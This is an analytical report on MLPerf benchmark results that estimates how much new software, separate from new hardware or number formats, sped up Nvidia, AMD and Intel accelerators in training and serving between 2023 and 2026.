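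The November 2026 round suggests further progress on this model. NVIDIA compares Vera Rubin with an entry of 1,024 GB300 GPUs that took 8.03 minutes, or 8,220 GPU-minutes. The June round had no GB300 result at that size, but it had results at smaller and larger ones:

| Round | GB300 GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 256 | 33.43 | 8,560 |
| June 2026 | 512 | 17.52 | 8,970 |
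| June 2026 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,340 |
| November 2026 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,220 |

Total GPU time normally rises with the number of chips, so a 1,024-GPU run in June would have needed more than 8,970 GPU-minutes, and probably around 10,000. On this basis, the GB300 gained at least 9% in five months, and more likely about 20%. The estimate assumes that MLCommons left the test unchanged and that the submitters were equally skilled. Chance could explain a gain at the low end of this range, but not one near the middle.

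### Vera Rubin's reruns

The first training results for Vera Rubin came out in November 2026, and Nvidia reported software gains on the same day. It reran three of the seven tests with a newer software stack and cut the training times of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and DLRMv4, a recommendation model. Hardware changes are unlikely to explain the shorter times, but MLCommons has not reviewed the reruns, and Nvidia chose which tests to report.

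The June 2025 reruns are a reason to take such figures seriously. The unreviewed GB200 time for fine-tuning was 10.34 minutes, compared with the official 11.14, and reviewed entries a year later were well below both.

The reruns also show that a chip's first score can depend on when the round's deadline falls. Submitters have to freeze their software before the deadline, while a new chip's software is still changing quickly. If the deadline had been a few weeks later, Vera Rubin's first scores would have been better on at least three tests.

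### Does software double a chip's training speed?

When the June 2024 results came out, Dave Salvator, a director at Nvidia, said in a press briefing that "we will typically get two to 2.5x more performance" from software over the life of a product, VentureBeat reported. He didn't name a test or a starting date, and his estimate may include serving as well as training.

The H100's GPT-3 results fall well short of it. They improved 1.3-fold in 17 months, mostly in the first year. But the measurements started late, in June 2023, when Nvidia had already been tuning the H100's software for at least seven months. If GPT-3 had gained as much as BERT did in that period (1.17-fold), the total improvement would be about 1.5-fold (1.17 × 1.3).

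A doubling from the June 2023 baseline is also hard to imagine because of utilization. Starting from 36% of the FP8 peak, a twofold gain would require 72%, and a 2.5-fold gain 90%. Well-tuned kernels for large matrix multiplications reach 80–90% of peak, but a training run also includes attention, communication and weight updates. The H100 has no FP4 circuits to raise the limit, so only a method that needs less arithmetic could have raised it, and the closed division leaves little room for such methods.

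Stable Diffusion comes much closer to doubling, with a 1.8-fold gain in seven months. An earlier start or a few more rounds of tuning could bring such a test to a twofold gain. On the GB200, two language-model tests ran about 1.4 times as fast within a year. Another gain of that size would roughly double the original speed, but the first probably relied on moving from FP8 to FP4, which Nvidia can do only once.

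There is less evidence for older chips. Nvidia's main chip in the first two MLPerf rounds was the V100, released in 2017. Mattson and colleagues found an average gain of 1.3-fold between those rounds, which were only about six months apart, but that figure includes some rule changes and isn't specific to the V100. In its accounts of the H100 rounds, Nvidia gives A100 results mainly as a baseline for the newer chip. In Dao's measurements, a single new kernel, FlashAttention-2, sped up training on the A100 by 4–29%, depending on the length of the texts, but these results don't measure the total gain over the chip's life.

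Salvator's range is therefore plausible for a model that leaves the chip idle much of the time, or for a chip that starts using a lower-precision number format after its first results. For training a large language model without changing the format, a lifetime speedup of 1.3 to 1.5 times fits the published results better.

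## Serving results on unchanged Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chips have gained more from new software in serving than in training. The H100 became 1.3 times as fast at training GPT-3 over 17 months, but up to 2.9 times as fast at serving GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, in six months. The largest recent serving gain was 2.77-fold, on GB300 racks between September 2025 and April 2026. About half of that gain came from software that loses less throughput when users need quick answers.

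### The H100 and H200, 2023–2025

NVIDIA reports that the H100's throughput on GPT-J rose 2.4-fold in the offline scenario and 2.9-fold in the server scenario between September 2023, when the model entered MLPerf Inference, and March 2024. The company credits its serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, which brought continuous batching, a paged cache and a faster attention kernel. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of GPUs, but that number has little effect on speed per chip in this case. GPT-J's weights take up about 12 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each GPU can run its own copy of the model independently.

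A bigger uncertainty is which number format the September 2023 entry used. NVIDIA lists FP8 among the causes of the speedup but does not name the earlier format. If it was a 16-bit format, switching to FP8 could account for up to a factor of two, leaving factors of at least 1.2 in the offline scenario and 1.45 in the server scenario for the other changes.

Progress on Llama 2 70B was slower. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* reports that the H100's throughput rose 1.5-fold between March 2024 and April 2025, but gives neither the scenario nor the chip count. The chip count matters more for this model, which engineers tend to split across several GPUs because its FP8 weights take up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory and leave little room for the KV cache.

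NVIDIA adds that the H200 "extends that increase to 1.6x". This seems to compare an H200 in 2025 with an H100 in 2024, although it could mean that the H200 gained 1.6-fold on its own earlier result. In March 2024 the H200 was up to 28% faster than the H100 on this test at the same power, so if the comparison is with the H100, the H200's own gain would be about 25% (1.6 ÷ 1.28 = 1.25). That is close to the "up to 27%" that NVIDIA reported for the H200's software gains between March and August 2024.

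Comparisons between H200 results also depend on power. In March 2024, Nvidia entered some H200s that ran at 1,000 watts instead of 700, using special cooling. On Llama 2 70B they were 11% faster in the server scenario and 14% faster offline, about half the software gain reported five months later.

All these results come from the closed division. In the open division, Nvidia achieved higher throughput on the same H100s in March 2024. Setting some of Llama 2 70B's weights to zero raised offline throughput by 33%, and removing parts of GPT-J raised it by nearly 40%. The altered Llama model also wrote shorter answers than the original.

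### The GB300's first six months

The GB300 made its MLPerf debut in September 2025 with a 72-GPU rack. NVIDIA compares those results with the best GB300 entries of April 2026:

| Test | Scenario | September 2025 (tokens per second per GPU) | April 2026 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
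| Llama 3.1 405B | Offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

On both models, the server scenario gained more than the offline one. Dividing server throughput by offline throughput gives the share of the system's speed that remains under the response limits. The server speedup is therefore a product of two factors:

server speedup = offline speedup × change in the server-to-offline ratio

| Test | Server ÷ offline, September 2025 | Server ÷ offline, April 2026 | Offline speedup | Ground recovered | Server speedup |
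|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 82% | 1.68 | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76% | 96% | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.52 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the general speedup and the recovery under response-time limits contributed almost equally. The split is approximate because NVIDIA took the April figures from three different entries, so the server and offline results may come from different submitters.

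The response limits are hard to meet at this throughput. In DeepSeek-R1's server scenario, the first token must arrive within two seconds, and each user must then get at least 12.5 tokens per second. If every user gets exactly that minimum, 2,907 tokens per second means about 233 answers in progress on each GPU, and 8,064 means about 645. New prompts arrive at random times, and the system has to process them without delaying the answers already in progress.

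Better balancing of prompts across GPUs probably helped the server scenario more for this reason, since the software can sort offline requests in advance.

The GB200 and H200 had low starting points too, like the GB300. In September 2025, NVIDIA also published DeepSeek-R1 results for a GB200 rack, whose server throughput was 58% of its offline throughput, and unreviewed results for eight H200s, whose server throughput was 44% of offline. The serving software evidently handled this model poorly under response-time limits on all three chips.

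The recovery can't continue for long, because server throughput should not normally exceed offline throughput. On DeepSeek-R1, server throughput is 82% of offline throughput, so closing the gap would raise it by about 22%, compared with only about 5% on Llama 3.1 405B.

### How much of the gain was due to Nebius

The April server result on DeepSeek-R1 came from the cloud company Nebius, so newer software may not explain the whole gain. Because the server gain is calculated from Nebius's entry, that entry can't also independently confirm it, although NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* describes partners' entries as independent confirmation of Nvidia's software gains.

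Nvidia's own entry in the same round is a better check. It used 288 GB300 GPUs in four racks. Dividing its totals by 288 gives 5,400 tokens per second per GPU in the server scenario and 8,661 offline, which are 1.86 and 1.48 times the September 2025 figures. Nebius's server result per GPU was 49% higher than Nvidia's, on the same type of GPU.

Using four racks probably explains only a small part of the difference. In September 2026, NVIDIA reported 99% scaling efficiency from one GB300 rack to four. If scaling was nearly as good in April, Nebius must have had a better configuration or host setup. In that case, the 2.77 came from a very well-tuned system, and an operator who installed the same software with ordinary settings could have gained considerably less.

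Results from a year after the debut support a large gain that doesn't depend on Nebius. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the September 2026 figures for 288-GPU systems, while the 2025 figures are for single 72-GPU racks.

| DeepSeek-R1, tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 | September 2026 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, server | 2,327 | 5,550 | 2.39 |
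| GB200, offline | 4,024 | 7,261 | 1.80 |
| GB300, server | 2,907 | 7,042 | 2.42 |
| GB300, offline | 5,842 | 9,393 | 1.61 |

Microsoft Azure ran the later GB200 system, and the GB300 system appears to be Nvidia's own. Within a year, server throughput rose about 2.4-fold on both chips, reaching about 75% of offline throughput. The larger systems may have lost some speed to communication, in which case the figures slightly understate the software gain. Even so, Nebius's April result was higher than Nvidia's four-rack result from September.

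### Cost per token

If a GPU's hourly cost stays the same, the cost of a token falls in proportion to the rise in throughput:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

With an invented price of $4 per GPU-hour, the GB300's DeepSeek-R1 results give:

| Scenario | September 2025 | April 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $0.38 | $0.14 | 64% |
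| Offline | $0.19 | $0.11 | 41% |

The percentages don't depend on the price. A 2.77-fold speedup cuts the cost to 1 ÷ 2.77, or 36%, of its earlier level. This is a 64% reduction, consistent with Nvidia's claim of more than 60%. The extra cost of quick responses fell more steeply, from about 19 cents per million tokens to between 2 and 3 cents.

NVIDIA also calculates token cost as the reciprocal of throughput, and acknowledges that it is not an official MLPerf metric. The calculation assumes that enough requests arrive to keep the GPUs busy. An operator whose racks are half idle at night still pays for those hours, and faster software lowers that bill only if the operator can rent out the spare capacity or use fewer GPUs. The hourly cost may also rise slightly because busier GPUs use more electricity.

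### Gains in September 2026

For the September 2026 round, NVIDIA reported that new software had raised performance by up to 1.6 times over April. It cites three entries but doesn't name the test or the scenario. The published totals allow several comparisons for the GB300, and none of them reaches 1.6:

| Test | Scenario | GPUs | April 2026 (tokens per second) | September 2026 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
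| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 288 | 2,494,310 | 2,705,130 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 288 | 1,555,110 | 2,028,030 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | probably 72 | 250,634 | 260,098 | 1.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Offline | 72 | 1,046,150 | 1,197,710 | 1.14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 72 | 1,096,770 | 1,160,490 | 1.06 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | probably 72 | 677,199 | 669,305 | 0.99 |

Nvidia doesn't state how many GPUs it used for the April interactive results. The September results all used 72. If the April systems had used 288, the gain per GPU would be about fourfold, far more than the maximum gain Nvidia reports, so they much more likely used a single 72-GPU rack.

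The two DeepSeek-R1 results on 288 GPUs are the best evidence for a software gain, because the chip count is the same and Nvidia appears to have run both systems. They show the same pattern as the previous six months. Offline throughput rose only 8%, while the server-to-offline ratio rose from 62% to 75%, which increased server throughput by a further factor of 1.20.

GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, gained more offline than in the server scenario. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reported the April results, in which the server result was 5% higher than the offline one. Offline runs have no response-time limits and should be at least as fast, which suggests that Nebius had not found the best offline settings. In CoreWeave's September entry, the offline result was higher again, so part of the 14% offline gain probably comes from correcting a weak baseline.

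Nvidia's figure of 1.6 could come from a single-rack comparison that is missing from its tables of best results, or from another test. Nvidia also mentions further gains from software finished after the deadline, but MLCommons has not reviewed those gains. For the two large language models in the table, the typical gain over these five months was between 0% and 30%.

### Why serving has gained more than training

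Serving starts much further below the chip's peak arithmetic speed. A DeepSeek-R1 token passes through about 37 billion weights, each of which requires two operations, so the GB300's offline result in April 2026 corresponds to:

2 × 37 billion × 9,821 tokens per second = 727 teraFLOP/s per GPU

According to NVIDIA, Blackwell Ultra has 1.5 times the FP4 peak of Blackwell, or about 15,000 teraFLOP/s. Utilization was therefore about 5%, and it was 1.4% at the GB300's debut in the server scenario. These estimates leave out attention and prompt processing, but even doubled they would be far below the 46% that the H100 reached in GPT-3 training. Memory and communication will limit serving software to well below the arithmetic peak. Still, utilization could double from 1.4% without reaching those limits, whereas doubling the H100's 46% would require almost perfect use of the chip.

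Response-time limits are another source of gains for serving, one that training lacks. In offline tests, which have no such limits, serving gains are much closer to training gains. Llama 3.1 405B became 1.21 times as fast on the GB300 in six months, similar to the 1.27-fold gain in GPT-3 training on 512 H100s in a year. DeepSeek-R1 became 1.68 times as fast, a larger gain than most in training but smaller than the 1.8-fold gain in Stable Diffusion training.

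How a system meets these limits can greatly affect its throughput. For the interactive test of Llama 3.1 405B in September 2025, Nvidia used some GPUs in a GB200 rack to read prompts and others to generate answers. Nvidia says this contributed significantly to per-GPU throughput nearly 1.5 times that of an eight-B200 system, which did both jobs on the same chips. The rack's faster links between GPUs also helped, so 1.5 times is an upper limit on the gain from the software change alone.

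Serving software for language models is also newer than training software. When MLPerf introduced GPT-J in 2023, continuous batching and paged caches were only beginning to spread, and Nvidia's entries gained from several such methods within one round. Nvidia had already been tuning large training runs for years when MLPerf added GPT-3 to its training tests.

### Which models gain the most

As in training, gains are often largest on models that are new to MLPerf. DeepSeek-R1 was new when the GB300 first appeared, and it was the first test in the suite with so many experts per layer. Nvidia had to redesign its attention and expert kernels and write new ones for communication. No other company's chips ran the test in that round, so Nvidia was also under less pressure to perfect its entry. Gains were smaller in both scenarios on Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been used in one round and sends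 every token through all its weights, a design that engineers knew well.

A new test doesn't guarantee a large gain, however. Llama 3.1 8B joined the suite in the same round as DeepSeek-R1, but Lambda reports that between September 2025 and April 2026 eight B200s gained at most 9% on it over the best earlier results on identical hardware. Lambda attributes the gain to newer versions of TensorRT-LLM and CUDA. Existing software already suited the model, which fits on a single GPU and doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design. GPT-OSS 120B does use one, but it entered MLPerf after Nvidia had spent months improving its software for DeepSeek-R1, and it gained only 6–14% in the offline and server scenarios by the next round.

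The interactive tests were also new in April 2026, and their results hardly changed afterward. For DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's first interactive entry already used separate chips for each phase of inference, experts spread over many GPUs and multi-token prediction. These methods raised the baseline, so comparing April with September doesn't show their effect.

The most extreme case of immature software may be Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text and joined MLPerf in April 2026. Red Hat reports that its best entry on B200s beat the best one on the newer B300s by 50% in the server scenario. The highest server result on any Nvidia system was 68 queries per second, so the best B300 entry can't have exceeded about 45. In September, eight B300s reached 116 queries per second and eight B200s reached 69. If the April B300 system also had eight GPUs, the B300 became at least 2.6 times as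 fast in five months. Nvidia reported a 1.6-fold speedup for the round, but that figure may cover only its own entries.

Gains on older tests tend to be small. In September 2026, eight B200s served Llama 2 70B offline at 12,838 tokens per second per GPU, slightly below the previous year's best figure for any Nvidia chip, 12,934. If a B200 or GB200 set that earlier record, a year of new software produced no measurable gain for these chips on this test.

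## Results on unchanged AMD and Intel chips

Far fewer same-chip comparisons exist for AMD and Intel than for Nvidia, and some must be calculated from published ratios. AMD's chips have gained between 0% and about 20% from one MLPerf result to a later one when the number format stayed the same. The largest gain was on Intel's Gaudi 2, which doubled its GPT-3 training speed in five months but switched from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format at the same time.

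### What the MI300X needed for its first result

AMD and Nvidia argued publicly about the MI300X's speed in December 2023, but the chip had no MLPerf result until August 2024, when one was published for Llama 2 70B. TechSpot reports that an eight-GPU server reached 23,514 tokens per second in the offline scenario and 21,028 in the server scenario. AIwire's *AMD Achieves Strong MLPerf Inference Results with Instinct MI300X GPUs* (2024), written by two AMD engineers, puts this performance within 2–3% of that of a system with eight Nvidia H100s.

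The MI300X had circuits for FP8 from the start, but much of its serving software did not use them. AMD converted the model's weights to FP8, added FP8 support to the serving engine vLLM, upgraded its hipBLASLt library and stored the KV cache in FP8. It also wrote new attention kernels, fused several smaller operations and made vLLM's scheduler faster.

They also let vLLM process far more requests at once. Its default limit was 256, which AMD raised to 2,048 for the offline scenario and, because of the response limits, only 768 for the server scenario. A rough calculation shows why the default suited this chip badly:

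- Memory left for the cache: 192 GB − 70 GB of weights = 122 GB
- Cache per token: 80 layers × 2,048 numbers × 1 byte = 164 kilobytes
- Capacity: 122 GB ÷ 164 kilobytes ≈ 745,000 tokens

With 256 requests, each would have room for about 2,900 tokens. The test allows at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and 1,024 of answer, so part of the memory would always go unused. With 2,048 requests, each has room for about 360 tokens, and memory probably limits the batch before the 2,048-request limit does. A 16-bit cache would have held half as many tokens.

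AMD didn't publish the MI300X's speed without these changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much speed they added. The August 2024 result is the starting point for measuring later gains.

### Dividing MangoBoost's result by four

The next MI300X result came in April 2025 from MangoBoost, a company that sells software and hardware for AI data centers. It used 32 GPUs in four nodes. AMD (2025) published a chart comparing this result with its own single-node result from August. MangoBoost's result was 4.4 times as high, but nearly all of that difference comes from having four times as many chips.

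| MI300X, Llama 2 70B (tokens per second) | August 2024, one node | April 2025, four nodes | April 2025, per node | Speedup per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 23,514 | 103,182 | 25,796 | 1.10 |
| Server | 21,028 | 93,039 | 23,260 | 1.11 |

Dividing by the number of nodes is fairly safe here. An MI300X can hold the entire model, so every GPU can run its own copy and the nodes hardly need to communicate. When AMD later ran the same test on its newer MI355X, four nodes were 3.9 times as fast as one. If MangoBoost's system scaled equally well, the gain per node was about 12–13%.

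MangoBoost used its own serving software, LLMBoost, so that gain is not due to AMD alone. The published figures don't show how much faster AMD's software had become by then.

In September 2025, Dell and MangoBoost entered single MI300X nodes. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* (2025) says that they came within 1% of its reference performance, without giving the throughput. But it does give the throughput of a mixed cluster of four MI300X nodes and two MI325X nodes, and says that the cluster ran at 94% of the speed the separate nodes would predict. A single MI325X node reached 32,028 tokens per second in the server scenario, according to Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026), a study that AMD commissioned. The implied figure for one MI300X node is:

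(153,076 ÷ 0.94 − 2 × 32,028) ÷ 4 ≈ 24,700 tokens per second

This is 1.17 times the August 2024 result, and the offline figures give a ratio of about 1.18. If the cluster's efficiency in the server scenario was really 92% or 96%, the first ratio would be 1.22 or 1.13. So the MI300X probably became 15–20% faster at this test in just over a year.

The H100 gained much more than the MI300X on the same model, 1.5-fold between March 2024 and April 2025. But its baseline is from the test's first round, one round earlier than the MI300X's. The H200 gained up to 27% between those two rounds. If the H100 gained about as much, it sped up by a factor of only 1.18 over the following seven months, close to the MI300X's 1.10 to 1.13 over the same period.

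AMD also had less to gain in the server scenario. At its debut, the MI300X kept 89% of its offline throughput under the response-time limits, while the GB300 kept 50% on DeepSeek-R1.

### AMD's claims for its software releases

Outside MLPerf, AMD has claimed much larger gains on the MI300X. When it presented ROCm 7 in June 2025, it said inference was on average 3.5 times as fast as with ROCm 6, and training three times as fast. AMD measured inference speed with three language models on eight MI300Xs, in batches of 1 to 256 requests.

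The two systems in the inference comparison ran different versions of vLLM as well as ROCm. The older system used vLLM 0.3.3, from early 2024, and the newer one used vLLM 0.8.5, from spring 2025. The 3.5x speedup therefore includes more than a year of work on vLLM, much of it by people outside AMD. The baseline also predates the MI300X's MLPerf debut, for which AMD had to extend vLLM. A large part of the speedup could have come before August 2024, which would be consistent with a gain of 15–20% afterward.

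The baseline matters even more for a newly released model. AMD said in April 2025 that it had made DeepSeek-R1 run four times as fast on the MI300X in 14 days. Performance on a well-tuned model doesn't improve that quickly, so the starting point was probably a version that ran correctly but had hardly any kernels written for it.

AMD's figures for AITER, its library of tuned kernels, show that individual kernels can speed up far more than the whole model. AMD advertised decoding up to 17 times as fast and attention up to 14 times as fast, but only "over 2×" for the throughput of a whole language model. By Amdahl's law, making one operation 17 times as fast doubles the overall speed only if that operation used to take 53% of the running time. AMD's figures are best cases on different tasks, so an operator shouldn't expect even the twofold gain on a model that already runs well.

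### Serving on the MI325X and MI355X

The MI325X is closely related to the MI300X but has more memory. Arunachalam and colleagues report that the MI325X's performance on Llama 2 70B improved by about 2% offline and 4% in the server scenario between its MLPerf debut in April 2025 and the September round. They rearranged the weights in main memory so that the matrix kernels could skip a step through the chip's small shared memory, then reselected the best kernel for each matrix shape. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, gained about 8% offline.

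Published results on Llama 2 70B then stopped improving. MangoBoost's MI325X node reached 31,889 tokens per second in the April 2026 server test, slightly less than AMD's 32,028 the previous September. The software for the MI300X already suited the MI325X well, so there was probably little left to improve.

AMD launched the MI355X only six weeks before the deadline for the September 2025 round and called the chip's first results preliminary. It entered them in the open division but followed the closed division's rules. Mujtaba reports in *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* that the system reached 93,045 tokens per second on eight GPUs in the offline scenario.

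By April 2026 the offline figure was 103,480, according to a sample run in *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). The guide's server figure matches AMD's official result, so its offline figure is very likely official too. Both rounds used eight GPUs and MXFP4, so the 11% gain is one of the cleanest measurements available for an AMD chip.

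### How much of AMD's progress came from FP4

AMD more often advertises the speedup from the MI325X to the MI355X, which is 3.1x in the server scenario. Principled Technologies notes that this includes a move from FP8 to FP4. Because the MI355X's peak throughput is twice as high in FP4 as in FP8, it divides the gain by two and attributes the remaining 1.5x to the newer GPU.

Dividing by two probably credits FP4 with too much. Arunachalam and colleagues found that FP4 matrix multiplications took about 62% of the computation time on the MI355X. If they would have taken twice as long in FP8 and everything else had stayed the same, the move to FP4 made the whole job faster by:

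0.62 × 2 + 0.38 = 1.62

The MI325X offline figure of about 34,500 tokens per second comes from AMD's statement that the MI355X was 2.7 times as fast in September 2025.

| Step | Offline tokens per second after it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| MI325X in FP8, September 2025 | about 34,500 | |
| New chip | about 57,000 | 1.67 |
| FP8 to FP4 | 93,045 | 1.62 |
| Seven months of software | 103,480 | 1.11 |

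The total speedup is 3.0x, and software without a format change contributed the least. The split between chip and format is only an estimate, because the calculation doesn't account for the extra room that smaller weights leave for the cache, and the factor for the new chip includes any difference in how well AMD had tuned the two GPUs.

StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* reports even larger improvements over prior rounds, 4.4 times offline and 4.8 times in the server scenario, and attributes them mainly to FP4. These ratios match the MI355X's April 2026 results divided by the MI300X's August 2024 results, so they include the effects of two changes of chip and 19 months of software work. FP4 can't be the main cause if it contributed only a factor of about 1.6.

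The September 2026 round adds little evidence about software-only speedups. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a cluster of 512 MI355Xs had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1, ahead of Nvidia systems with 288 GPUs. That compares whole systems of different sizes, and AMD's own April entries did not include the model, so they provide no baseline. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* mentions new tests, a new GPU and several leading scores in September, but no speedup over April on the same chip, and AMD would probably have advertised a large one.

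### Partners' results

Results have varied less between submitters on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's GB300, where Nebius got 49% more throughput per GPU than Nvidia did in one test. In April 2026, partners' results on the MI355X were within 4% of AMD's own, according to Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. For example, Dell's server result on Llama 2 70B was 3.5% lower than AMD's.

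The tests leave less room for partners' results to differ from AMD's. Llama 2 70B fits on a single AMD GPU, so a partner doesn't have to decide how to split the model. AMD also publishes its complete software setup, the converted weights and the scripts that run them. Because the results agree closely, it is reasonable to compare AMD's MI325X result with MangoBoost's later one. The agreement doesn't show whether a customer with a different model and no ready-made setup from AMD would get similar performance.

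AMD's text-to-video entry in the same round had more room for improvement. It used Wan 2.2, a model new to MLPerf. At the submission deadline, the MI355X ran at 93% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 when generating one video at a time. AMD says further tuning raised this to 108%, a gain of 16% if the B200 figure stayed the same. MLCommons did not review the later result.

### Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B

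AMD first entered MLPerf Training in June 2025, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on the MI300X and MI325X. In November it entered both chips again, along with the MI350X and MI355X. The MI355X took 10.18 minutes, and AMD says it was 2.8 times as fast as the MI300X and 2.1 times as fast as the MI325X. The older chips therefore took about 28.5 and 21.4 minutes.

AMD describes both of these as improvements on June. For the MI300X, one can estimate the size of the gain from three published ratios:

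- MI300X in June 2025 to MI355X in June 2026: 3.5
- MI300X to MI355X, both in November 2025: 2.8
- MI355X from November 2025 to June 2026: 1.19

The MI300X's own gain between June and November 2025 is then 3.5 ÷ (2.8 × 1.19), or about 1.05. If AMD's "19%" means a reduction in training time rather than an increase in speed, the gain is closer to 1.01. Rounding in the three ratios could move either figure up or down by a few percentage points. The gain was small either way, and chance alone could produce one of this size.

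AMD lists many software changes for that round, including tuned matrix kernels, which it contributed to hipBLASLt, and a faster 16-bit attention kernel based on FlashAttention-3. It also moved from ROCm 6.4 to 7.0 and from PyTorch 2.6 to 2.8. Storing some intermediate results in eight bits saved enough memory that the GPUs no longer had to recalculate any of them.

Much of this work was probably aimed at the new MI350 series, which would explain why so many changes helped the MI300X so little. AMD also mentions a data-loading problem that made each accuracy check take 15 minutes instead of three. Fixing it can't account for the gain between rounds, because the MI300X's whole run took only about half an hour in June. Engineers more likely found and fixed the problem while preparing another test.

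The MI300X may still have had room to improve. The MI355X's peak speed in eight-bit formats is about 1.9 times as high, but it finished the job 2.8 times as fast with the same training code, so the software must have kept the older chip's matrix circuits less busy. Part of the reason may be the MI300X's smaller memory, which better software can't change.

The gains in the following seven months were larger. AMD (2026) reports them for both chips in the MI350 series, of which the MI350X is the lower-power version:

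| Test, November 2025 to June 2026 | MI355X | MI350X |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 19% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B training | 13% | 11% |

AMD moved from FP8 to MXFP4 in the same interval. In November it had said FP4 was not ready for production training because runs often had to switch back to FP8 partway through. By June it had a recipe it called "production-ready". The new format doubled the chips' peak speed, but training sped up by less than a fifth.

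FP4 could account for the whole gain on Llama 3.1 8B, since Lambda measured a gain of about the same size from FP4 alone on eight B200s. Fine-tuning gained more, so other software improvements may have contributed there. But Lambda didn't test FP4 on an AMD chip or in fine-tuning, so the comparison is rough.

Most of AMD's headline 3.5-fold speedup for fine-tuning came from the new chip. The MI355X contributed a factor of 2.8, the later move to FP4 and other software changes a factor of 1.19, and software on the older chip at most a few percent.

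### Gaudi 2 and Arc Pro

Intel's Gaudi 2 ran the GPT-3 test about twice as fast once its software began using the chip's previously idle FP8 circuits. In June 2023, 384 of these chips completed the test in 311.9 minutes using BF16. In November, the same number took 153.6 minutes using FP8, a speedup of 2.03 times in five months. The H100 gained about 10% on the same test over that period. Nvidia's software had already used FP8 for its first GPT-3 entry in June, so the H100's baseline already included the gain from FP8.

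FP8 alone can't double the speed of a whole training run, so Intel must have improved other parts of its software too, although the two training times don't show how much those improvements contributed. Owners of Gaudi 2 chips got the whole speedup without buying new hardware, but Intel can't repeat the part that came from switching to FP8.

The other Intel chip with a same-chip gain is the Arc Pro B60, a graphics card for workstations. Intel reports an improvement of up to 1.18 times from September 2025 to April 2026, which is the best result and not the average. The 1.8 times that NAND Research reports for the same April round compares the newer Arc Pro B70 with the B60, so it is not a same-chip gain.

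### Do chips with younger software gain more?

One would expect so, since engineers fix the worst problems first. The comparisons so far offer only partial support:

| Chip | Test | Period | Speedup | Format change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Llama 2 70B serving | Aug 2024 – Sep 2025 | about 1.17 | None |
| MI300X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | Jun – Nov 2025 | about 1.01–1.05 | None |
| MI325X | Llama 2 70B, server | Apr 2025 – Apr 2026 | 1.04 | None |
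| MI325X | Stable Diffusion XL, offline | Apr – Sep 2025 | 1.08 | None reported |
| MI355X | Llama 2 70B, offline | Sep 2025 – Apr 2026 | 1.11 | None |
| MI355X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | Nov 2025 – Jun 2026 | 1.19 | FP8 to FP4 |
| MI355X | Llama 3.1 8B training | Nov 2025 – Jun 2026 | 1.13 | FP8 to FP4 |
| Arc Pro B60 | Best case | Sep 2025 – Apr 2026 | up to 1.18 | Not stated |
| Gaudi 2 | GPT-3 training | Jun – Nov 2023 | 2.03 | BF16 to FP8 |

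The MI325X, whose software AMD had largely developed for an earlier chip, gained less in serving than the MI300X and MI355X. That fits the hypothesis, but the Llama 3.1 8B result fits less well. Although that test was new in November 2025, AMD gained less on it than on fine-tuning, which it had entered once before.

Nine comparisons, three of them for serving the same language model, are too few to settle the question. They also leave out the early period, when software probably improves fastest. AMD entered the MI300X in MLPerf only when it could nearly match the H100, so the results don't include any gains from the eight months before that.

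The best available test compares AMD and Nvidia on the same task over the same months. In September 2025 the newly launched MI355X served Llama 2 70B offline at 11,631 tokens per second per GPU, about 10% below Nvidia's best figure of 12,934. By April 2026 the MI355X had reached 12,935. AMD says this tied with the B200, so Nvidia's older Blackwell chip had hardly improved, if at all. Both companies used four-bit formats. The MI355X, which had the younger software, gained more than the B200, but its gain was only about 11%.

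## Library releases and what ordinary users gain

Experts spend weeks tuning an MLPerf entry for one model on one system, while most users install a public release and keep settings close to the defaults. These users also gain from new software, but sometimes much later than MLPerf results suggest. A poorly chosen setting can lose them more speed than a year of releases adds.

### H100 training with public software

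SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has tracked the H100's training speed under NeMo, Nvidia's public training framework. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, give the utilization of 128 H100s training GPT-3 175B with successive releases:

| Number format | January 2024 release | December 2024 release | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | 1.57 |
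| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 1.34 |

The speedup is attributed to better fused matrix kernels and communication code that occupies fewer of the chip's processors, among other changes. At a constant $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of FP8 training fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens.

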